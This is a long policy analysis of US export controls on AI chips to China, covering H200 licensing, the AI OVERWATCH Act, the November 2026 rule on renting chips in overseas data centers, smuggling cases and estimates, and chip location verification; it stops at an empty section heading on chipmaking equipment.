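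A US laboratory can test a chip's capabilities but cannot determine who will use it. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who found "significant verification challenges" in the certifications because buyers can pass the chips on once they are in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the terms in February, telling Congress that Nvidia "must live with" them.

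### Approved but not shipped

In applying the rule, BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell China between December 2025 and May 2026 (879,868 of 3.4 million), according to licensing records that Mast released on November 19, 2026. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and about 150,000 for ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, each split evenly between Nvidia and AMD. The ride-hailing company Didi got approval for almost 100,000.

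Khawam reports an estimate that the rule's 50 percent cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. By May 11, BIS had approved almost that many.

The approved buyers include Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 43,000 chips for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. Together, the four companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review. Commerce answered that its licensing follows the January rule.

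None of the chips had shipped by May 11. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

The Chinese government has also held back sales of Nvidia's AI chips. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain supposed security risks in the chip, and the government told companies not to buy it. When Trump cleared the H200 for sale, Beijing held emergency meetings and told the largest technology companies to pause their orders. It later gave some of them conditional approval, reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. American licensing terms caused further delays.

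Khawam suggests that Beijing rejected the H20 partly to protect Chinese chipmakers and partly to press for a better chip. If so, the pressure worked, since Washington offered the H200 within months. McGuire thinks Beijing's later hesitation over the H200 was also "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because Chinese developers are badly short of computing power.

By November 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China even under license. The company announced this on an earnings call during the 11 days when Huang was out of his job. It later said the approvals had come with strict conditions and limited volumes.

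### The arguments for and against selling

Supporters of sales make two main arguments. David Sacks, the White House "AI czar" when the policy changed, argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. Lutnick said more bluntly in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Kessler made the second argument in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release on the January rule, saying that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

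The other argument is economic. The former congressman writing in Townhall says overseas sales pay for American research and keep specialized suppliers in business. He also warns that "once customers invest in a competing system, winning them back becomes considerably harder."

Opponents of the sales say China's greatest shortage in AI is computing power. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called China's shortage of advanced chips "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI". Chinese researchers have also pointed to the shortage. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the shortage of chips.

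Senator Banks, quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), called the competition an arms race whose winner "will determine the future of global military superiority". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them, so both companies have a commercial interest in the policy.

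The effect of selling American AI chips to China depends largely on whether they replace Chinese chips or add to the total. If Chinese factories can already sell every AI chip they make, each imported H200 gives China more computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. A requirement to buy domestic chips alongside imports has the same effect. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media in January that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

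This makes the dependence argument hard to accept, at least while China's shortage lasts. Beijing understands Washington's plan and has taken steps to defeat it. The revenue argument is stronger because chip sales do bring in money, but it too is less convincing while chips are scarce.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would take some of these decisions away from the president. Khawam describes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January. It would require Commerce to notify that committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days before licensing an H200-class chip for China or another country of concern, or at least 60 days before during the summer recess. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale.

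The president could veto such a resolution, so Congress would normally have to override the veto to stop a sale. Congress has had the same power over major arms sales since the 1970s. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval, but none has blocked a sale.

The review has worked better in private than in public. By custom, the State Department consults the committees before it formally notifies Congress of an arms sale, and it generally waits if a committee leader objects. The chip bill might lead to a similar custom at Commerce. At the least, lawmakers would learn of approvals for Tencent and Alibaba before they took effect, rather than six months later.

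Commerce would have to refuse every license for more powerful chips, including Nvidia's top Blackwell models, with no exceptions or waivers. The same rule would apply to any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, that exceeds the lower thresholds for congressional review, even if it is much weaker than an H200. That provision is meant to keep Nvidia from designing another chip like the H20.

The January version would also cancel all existing licenses for the covered chips, including any still outstanding from the 880,000 approvals. Commerce would have to refuse new licenses until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the Senate version, summarizes it similarly: certifications, 30 days' notice, a ban on the most capable chips and faster exports to allies.

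The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) presented the bill in July as writing the H200 rule into law, which is a fair description of the limit it sets. Trump has repeatedly said that he does not want China to have Blackwells, but he also dropped his H20 ban within months. The bill would stop him from dropping the ban on Blackwells as well.

Reports differ on how long the ban in the revised bill would last. Lau and colleagues report that the bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, while Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months. Negotiators had yet to release the final text.

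Both reports could be right, judging by the January version. Its ban has no end date, but it freezes the performance thresholds until at least 24 months after the administration delivers its strategy. Commerce could then raise them if it consulted Congress, got other agencies' agreement and found no harm to national security. If negotiators have shortened the freeze to 18 months, the ban would still be permanent, but the administration could eventually exempt Blackwells by raising the thresholds. Trump might get that chance in the second half of 2028, in his last months in office.

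## Limits on renting AI chips in overseas data centers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's H100s could usually rent them. Tencent, for example, could contract with a data center in Malaysia, send its data and code there over the internet and get back a trained model. The chips stayed in Malaysia, so nobody had exported them to China.

For years, BIS reasoned that a company providing computing capacity does not send its customer any goods, software or technology. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this reasoning to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. In October 2023, BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. It did not say whether this applied to chips that a data center planned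 to rent to such a company.

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule to close the gap. The rule took effect on November 19, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS warned that rented chips could be used to train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

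### Who needs a license

The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a company to get a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in the restricted countries. Those companies' foreign subsidiaries count too. BIS will review applications case by case.

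Read literally, the requirement applies to the data center as a whole. If a Norwegian operator rents 1,000 H100s (about 15.8 million TPP) to Alibaba, its suppliers need a license for every additional AI chip they send to that site, including chips meant for Norwegian hospitals. The operator may therefore find it simpler to stop renting to Alibaba.

"Knowledge" of a forbidden use under the EAR includes awareness that it is highly probable, and a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the seller to find out how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data center will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

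Data center operators need licenses as well. If an operator bought its chips lawfully and later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the foreign country, even though the chips have not moved. The EAR normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but BIS has ruled out that exemption here, so servers assembled abroad are also covered.

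The rule also covers middlemen. According to Holland & Knight, BIS includes customers outside the restricted countries who train models for a restricted company, help train them, or provide models to it. The last category is very broad. If a Japanese startup rented 1,000 H100s in Osaka and sold a Shanghai bank access to its model, the Osaka data center might need a license, and its server supplier would have to find out about the bank. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may have to rewrite their contracts to get such information.

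The rule does not cover chips in American data centers because they have not been exported, as National Law Review points out. If Tencent lost access to its chips in Malaysia, the rule would not stop it from renting the same number in Texas.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos that a website shows each user. BIS argued that these systems do not pose the same security threat. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption could help ByteDance, which recommends videos on TikTok, and online retailers such as Alibaba.

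The exemption for recommender systems may be hard to police, since operators can switch a chip from ranking videos to training a language model. The exemption also seems to conflict with BIS's introduction to the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the regulation exempts operators serving recommender systems, but the introduction lets them continue for only 90 days before they need a license. The firm advises clients to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

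### What a company can do with 12 million TPP

National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, to exceed the limit. It takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s to reach it. The limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import each year without a license.

Dividing the limit of 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second at full speed. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is 40 percent of full speed, or 3 × 10^17 operations per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a company at the limit could therefore perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, around a ninth of the usual estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

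A company that rented as much computing power as the limit allows could not practically train a frontier model. It would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for the most advanced models.

A company with 758 H100s could still train good smaller models. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. Repeating that run on 758 H100s would take about five months, plus time for the experiments that come first. The same chips could also run finished models on a fairly large scale. A copy of V3 fits on two eight-chip H100 servers, so 758 chips, or about 95 servers, could run 47 copies at once.

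### Existing contracts and the older rule

Some data centers were already renting large amounts of computing power to restricted companies when the rule came out. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that applying by that date is not enough. BIS did not say what happens to an operator that applies well before the deadline and gets no answer.

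BIS also did not define the "significant volume" of computing power that triggers the deadline. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that anything over 12 million TPP probably counts. WilmerHale raises the more basic problem that BIS did not identify the prohibition that such a license would lift. An operator that continues an old contract does not ship or change anything, so it might be tempted to ignore the deadline. But it will eventually need new chips, and BIS could then refuse them.

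BIS also claims that some of this business was already illegal under the 2023 rule. It says the rule's phrase "for an entity" always covered chips for a data center where a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing power. BIS told companies that had violated this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

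BIS can argue that its 2009 opinion protected companies that rent out computing power, not suppliers that shipped chips knowing they were for a Chinese tenant. That argument is reasonable against suppliers but much less convincing against data center operators, who had good reason to rely on the opinion. An operator facing a penalty could claim that the government had not given it the fair notice the Constitution requires.

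Nvidia seems to have adopted a similar majority test. It told data center operators in November that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That split would satisfy the 2023 rule as BIS reads it, but in a data center with 100,000 H100s the other 49 percent would be far above the new limit.

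### Staying under the limit

An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster among connected buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which use a network to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so the buildings can be in different countries.

The limit applies to what each data center, or each group of linked data centers, provides to restricted companies, but there is no limit on how much one customer may rent in total. Tencent could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in total, without any of them needing a license under the new provision. Each site would have to be large enough that Tencent was not its main user.

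| Arrangement | Computing power for restricted companies | License needed under the new provision? | License needed under the 2023 rule, as BIS reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent rents 600 of 1,000 H100s in Norway | 9.5 million TPP | No | Yes |
| Tencent rents 1,000 of 100,000 H100s in Norway | 15.8 million TPP | Yes | No |
| Tencent and Alibaba each rent 500 of 10,000 H100s in Norway | 15.8 million TPP together | Probably | No |
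| Tencent rents 700 of 10,000 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites | 11.1 million TPP per site | Apparently not | No |
| Tencent rents 1,000 H100s in Texas | 15.8 million TPP | No | No |

The third case is uncertain because BIS did not clearly say whether operators must count separate restricted customers together, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes. The rule uses the plural "companies", so a careful operator would count them together.

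Ten scattered sites are less useful to Tencent than one large one, because it would have to connect them to train a single model across all of them, and BIS could then argue that they had become linked data centers. Tencent could more safely use each site for a separate task, such as running finished models or testing small ones.

BIS could still intervene. The new rule lets it send suppliers "is informed" letters, and the EAR separately forbid transactions intended to evade the controls. But BIS would first have to notice the pattern, and each operator would see only its own 700 chips.

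### Five countries and the Emirates

BIS also began requiring a license, whoever the user is, for AI chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unusually high. It will weigh American security interests and each country's export controls and cooperation with BIS when reviewing applications. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries where such chips now need a license regardless of the user. The secretary of commerce can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

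Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the supplier files monthly reports. These must include the product, its TPP, the quantity and everyone involved in the transaction (National Law Review, 2026). Microsoft can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Microsoft would still need a license to rent 1,000 H100s there to Tencent, because the data center provision has no exception for American operators.

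This advantage for American cloud companies may not last. President Trump has recently spoken of restricting the data centers they run abroad, though it is unclear what he intends.

A separate rule of July 2026 gives the United Arab Emirates easier terms. Most AI chips going there need a license, but BIS presumes that it will approve the application. No license is needed if the recipient and all the users are on a list of organizations that BIS has already cleared. The data center provision still applies, so an Emirati operator on the list cannot freely rent large clusters to Chinese companies.

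According to A&O Shearman, BIS also presumes approval for two broader groups of countries, except those under an arms embargo. These groups have long included Saudi Arabia. Under the written rules, a Saudi buyer now has a better chance of a license than a Singaporean one.

BIS has threatened to restrict exports to the United States from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, to impose new license requirements for chips, and to lower those countries' status in the export control system. Malaysia had already begun to tighten its oversight. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. These disclosures would help BIS find large clusters but would not identify the customers renting them.

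### Foundries and packagers

A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent AI chips might design its own and have a foreign foundry make them. In 2024 researchers found a Huawei AI processor containing silicon that TSMC had apparently made for another Chinese designer, Sophgo.

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule for foundries and the packaging companies that turn silicon into finished chips. The rule required them to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted data center chip unless they could show otherwise. They could do this by establishing that the chip's designer was "approved" or "authorized". Alternatively, the foundry or an approved packager could confirm that the chip had too few transistors, generally under 30 billion, to be a powerful AI processor.

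The November 2026 rule removes the transistor test for designers in countries where AI chips need a license, and for designers whose parent companies are there. Foundries and packagers now also need a license to deliver a data center AI chip anywhere in the world if BIS has neither approved nor authorized its designer.

Chip designers can be "authorized" only if they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, and Israel is not among those countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli advanced-chip designers that BIS has not already approved. Until a company applies to BIS and is approved, TSMC would need a license even to deliver the company's own chips to it in Israel.

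### Why BIS might need a new law

BIS calls the data center provision "a logical extension of existing controls". The Export Control Reform Act covers transfers of goods, software and technology, so BIS tied the license requirement to the chips and their use.

That works well when a supplier in California ships servers abroad, since BIS has long restricted exports by their intended use. It is harder to justify when a foreign operator already has the chips and is only signing a new customer. The requirement that operators get licenses for existing contracts is the most doubtful part of the rule, because nothing resembling an export has happened since the chips arrived.

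The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would remove most of this doubt. Commerce could require licenses for remote access to controlled equipment if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). BIS could then regulate the rental contract itself, without having to describe a new customer as a transfer of chips. It could presumably regulate rentals in Texas too. But the bill would not require Commerce to restrict anything, so a future administration could leave the power unused.

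The AI OVERWATCH Act might also limit rentals, depending on what negotiators did with the White House's request for additions on overseas data centers.

Eastland reports that negotiators cleared three chip bills for the defense bill, and the Remote Access Security Act is not among them. It will lapse on January 3 unless the Senate passes it. If it lapses, a company challenging the November rule could argue that BIS had asked Congress for this power and never received it. Courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress failed to pass, but BIS would still have to explain its 2009 advice.

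## Enforcement: smuggling, chip location checks and licensing staff

A license requirement works only if sellers obey it or the government catches those who don't. For AI chips, catching them usually means finding deliberately mislabeled shipments in countries where American agents have no police powers.

### How controlled chips reach China

Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so smugglers mainly have to deceive people outside the country. They need a buyer who looks harmless, paperwork naming a false end user and often a third country to ship through.

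Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. They bought from a supplier in North Carolina, which needed no export license to sell to a company in Texas. Hsu then sent chips to China and Hong Kong through Singapore and Malaysia with false shipping documents. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, Covering Katy reports.

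The same investigation led to charges, still unproven, against two other men. Prosecutors say workers in American warehouses peeled the Nvidia labels off chips, relabeled the chips with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and declared them as generic computer parts. One of the men allegedly agreed to have inspectors avoid mentioning China.

A much larger case involves servers from Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Wally Liaw, and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. They allege that a front company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of them in 2024 and 2025. The servers went through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and some continued to China in unmarked boxes. About $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros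 no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

The group allegedly set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. According to the indictment, as described in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, a contractor named Willy Sun helped stage them in December 2025 for a Commerce Department officer, who had come to see servers that were in fact already in China. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says it has cut ties with all three.

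### Estimates of the number smuggled

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling to China in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The paper put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers ran a simulation many times, drawing different values for unknowns such as the number of front companies and how much each one ordered. They modeled shell companies buying small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies buying large lots and passing some of the chips on.

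The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS thinks those figures are probably unreliable.

The main newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers 2024 and 2025 together. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many H100s. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and three times what China got from legal purchases of the H20.

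| Estimate | Period | Unit | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Chips | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | Chips | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two organizations' estimates for 2024 therefore roughly agree. Epoch's headline number is much higher because it covers another year and because smugglers moved on to Blackwell chips, each of which counts as more than two H100s.

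Epoch estimated smuggling in two ways. On the export side, it added up alleged cases totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, reduced the total for claims that might be false, and scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, which gave 700,000. Epoch then averaged the simulations to get its final estimate.

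The result depends heavily on the Supermicro servers and the chips apparently missing from Megaspeed, which together account for 252,000 of the 282,000, or 89 percent. No court has established either quantity. The estimate depends just as much on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists discover. Epoch assumes about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible (a footnote says 60 rather than 80). If the share is 10 percent, the known cases imply eight times as much smuggling as they would at 80 percent. The dealer figures are not an entirely independent check, because Epoch took much of the method behind them from CNAS.

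Trade statistics offer a better check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, because exporters have a strong reason to hide controlled servers from Malaysian customs, while importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. But part of the gap may have a legitimate cause, since the two countries can classify the same shipment differently, especially if it passes through Hong Kong.

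Very little of this trade can be traced shipment by shipment. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments in Southeast Asian and Indian trade records from 2023 to 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, far less than the Hsu case alone.

All these estimates are rough, but even the low end of Epoch's range is more than a few people could smuggle in their luggage. Smuggling on that scale requires companies that can order thousands of servers without arousing suspicion.

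### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company founded in 2023, is the most prominent company suspected of smuggling chips to China. By late 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage or at sites Nvidia had not visited. Under Epoch's model, it is possible that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

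Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

The Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of their Megaspeed investigation on November 17, 2026. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed an executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and Justice later took over the criminal case (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*).

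Commerce may have waited until November 23, 2026, to put Megaspeed on the Entity List because of the trade truce with Beijing. It had not added anyone else since October 2025, around the time of the truce, and had held off listing DeepSeek and the Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Investigators sometimes leave a suspect off the list to avoid alerting it, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025.

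A personal scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang ended the delay in adding Megaspeed to the Entity List. On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Other officials doubted the evidence, Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, and Beijing called the accusation groundless. On November 8, Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with her, and he resigned four days later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then complained publicly that Megaspeed was still not on the list. Commerce added it the same day that Nvidia's board, under pressure from Trump, reinstated Jensen Huang.

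The scandal helped the chip bills in Congress and led House Democrats to open an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the Commerce investigation. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats are also examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions.

Commerce listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand along with Megaspeed. BIS will review license applications to supply any of the seven under a presumption of denial (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026)). The listing changes little for Nvidia, which had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, but it binds other suppliers. It would do less to stop the same owners from setting up a new company under another name. While the affiliates rule remains suspended, the listing would not cover even a subsidiary wholly owned by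 Megaspeed.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

The dummy servers and the gap in Megaspeed's inventory raise the same problem. An inspector can see rows of equipment in a data center without learning whether the right chips are there, or whether they will still be there next month. One solution is to verify each chip's location over the internet.

To check where a chip is, a server at a known location sends it a request and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km between the server and the chip. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

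A server in Singapore could check whether a chip is in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, by timing the chip's reply to a signal. A reply over ordinary fiber within 2 milliseconds would put the chip within 200 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fiber. A strict auditor would allow for microwave links, which carry signals about 50 percent faster, but the reply would still take at least 17 milliseconds.

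A fast reply can rule out China, but a slow one doesn't prove that a chip is there, because indirect cable routes and busy networks add delays. A chip in Jakarta may look as distant as one in Shanghai. The result also depends on where the server is. Guangzhou is about 800 km from Hanoi, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule it out. Ruling out all of China from there would require a reply in about a millisecond.

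Timing alone shows only that some machine responded from nearby. A smuggler could send the chip to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Johor to respond in its place. To detect this substitution, the manufacturer can store a secret key in each chip. The server includes a new random number in every request, and the chip signs that number with its key. The server can check the signature without knowing the key.

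Without the key, the computer in Johor would have to forward the question to Shenzhen and wait for the reply, which would take at least another 26 milliseconds over ordinary fiber. It couldn't collect signatures in advance, because it wouldn't know which random number to expect. But if the smuggler extracted the key, the computer in Johor could sign for the missing chip immediately. The key therefore has to be in tamper-resistant hardware, designed to make extraction difficult and expensive. Computing the signature also takes time, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the upper limit the server can set on the chip's distance.

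Such a check would have made the alleged Supermicro deception much harder, since a dummy server has no valid key. It would not show who was using a chip or what for, so chips in Johor rented by a Chinese company would pass. It also could not locate a chip that someone had unplugged. If 3,000 of a data center's 10,000 chips stopped responding, BIS would know which data center to visit, but not where the chips were.

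### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism in advanced AI chips sent abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, says every exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", Eastland reports. As introduced in May 2025, the bill gave Commerce 180 days to require location checks using whatever methods were already feasible. It would also have required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved, had reached a different user or showed signs of tampering.

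The choice between tracking and monitoring could matter a great deal, because a company might satisfy a weak inventory rule by filing lists of serial numbers, which prove little, as the dummy servers show.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group for American chipmakers, objected that such mechanisms were untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia made the same objection, but its own products have since weakened it. In December 2025 the company disclosed software that estimates which country a chip is in from how quickly the chip exchanges messages with Nvidia's servers. On November 30, 2026, the day before Huang's closed-door interview in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export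 control compliance*).

Fleet Intelligence began as a tool for managing data centers. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data such as temperature and power use to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On Blackwells and the newer Vera Rubin chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It can't do this on the older generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how audits will verify location.

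The industry's "untested" objection is still partly valid. Software that works for customers who want to monitor their own chips may not work against customers who want to deceive Nvidia, and Nvidia has not published a test against deception. The program also covers only just over 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Megaspeed alone may have imported more than that.

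Nvidia's requirement would not have caught Hsu, whose company bought its chips inside the United States. It also does not mention foreign universities or other buyers that aren't cloud companies. A law could cover all these buyers by requiring the mechanism in every chip Nvidia makes, regardless of where the chip is first sold. Still, it is now hard to argue that such a mechanism is infeasible, at least for a modest version that identifies which country a cooperative customer's newer chips are in.

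### Staff, budget and license delays

BIS had roughly 500 to 600 employees and a budget of $191 million in 2025. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit in three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement. The White House requested $313 million for BIS in fiscal 2026, and Congress approved about $235 million.

BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad in 2025. They visit prospective buyers before BIS grants a license and return after delivery to check whether the goods are where they should be. For years, a single officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand.

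In fiscal 2023, BIS handled almost 38,000 license applications, averaging 38 days each. Processing slowed badly in 2025, and by August thousands of applications were waiting. Federal rules allow up to 90 days to decide an application or send it to the president, but certain steps, including a visit to the buyer, don't count toward that limit.

BIS cannot easily hire temporary staff to clear a backlog of license applications, because reviewers have to understand what a chip can do, find out who owns the customer and judge whether the stated use is believable. Officials at State, Defense and Energy, who review many of the same applications, need similar knowledge.

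The November 2026 rule on remote access created several new groups of license applicants at once, including foundries and chip suppliers in Southeast Asia. It also set a single deadline, in February 2027, for data centers with existing Chinese contracts. The exemption for American cloud companies adds to the workload as well, because it generates monthly reports that BIS staff should read.

Even a modest increase in license applications can cause long delays. At 38,000 applications a year, BIS has to decide about 150 each working day. If applications rose by 10 percent and BIS hired nobody, it would have 3,800 undecided applications after a year, or about five weeks of work. A rule about AI chips could therefore delay a hospital supplier's application to export laboratory equipment.

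The same shortage affects enforcement. An officer in Singapore who spends a week checking a Malaysian company that wants to buy chips cannot use that week to look for chips another company has already bought. Location checks would make some of these visits unnecessary but would create new work. If a million chips abroad had to report regularly and 1 percent failed to report because of ordinary network faults, BIS would have 10,000 alerts to sort through, although many would come from the same few data centers.

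CNAS suggests paying informants to bring BIS leads. A Senate bill introduced in April 2025 would create such payments, modeled on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information helps to collect. CNAS also calculates that penalties in some of the reported 2024 smuggling cases could have exceeded $200 million each, more than BIS's budget that year. That money would normally go to the Treasury, so BIS would still need a larger budget from Congress to hire more people.

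## Controls on chipmaking equipment and the role of allies

Even if the United States refuses to sell AI chips to China, Huawei can design its own and have SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, make them. SMIC needs machines that no Chinese company can yet supply at the same quality and volume, so the United States also controls exports of those machines. But the most important ones are made in the Netherlands, and many of the others are made in Japan. To restrict their sale, the United States needs either its allies' agreement or a legal claim over their exports.

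### What the machines do

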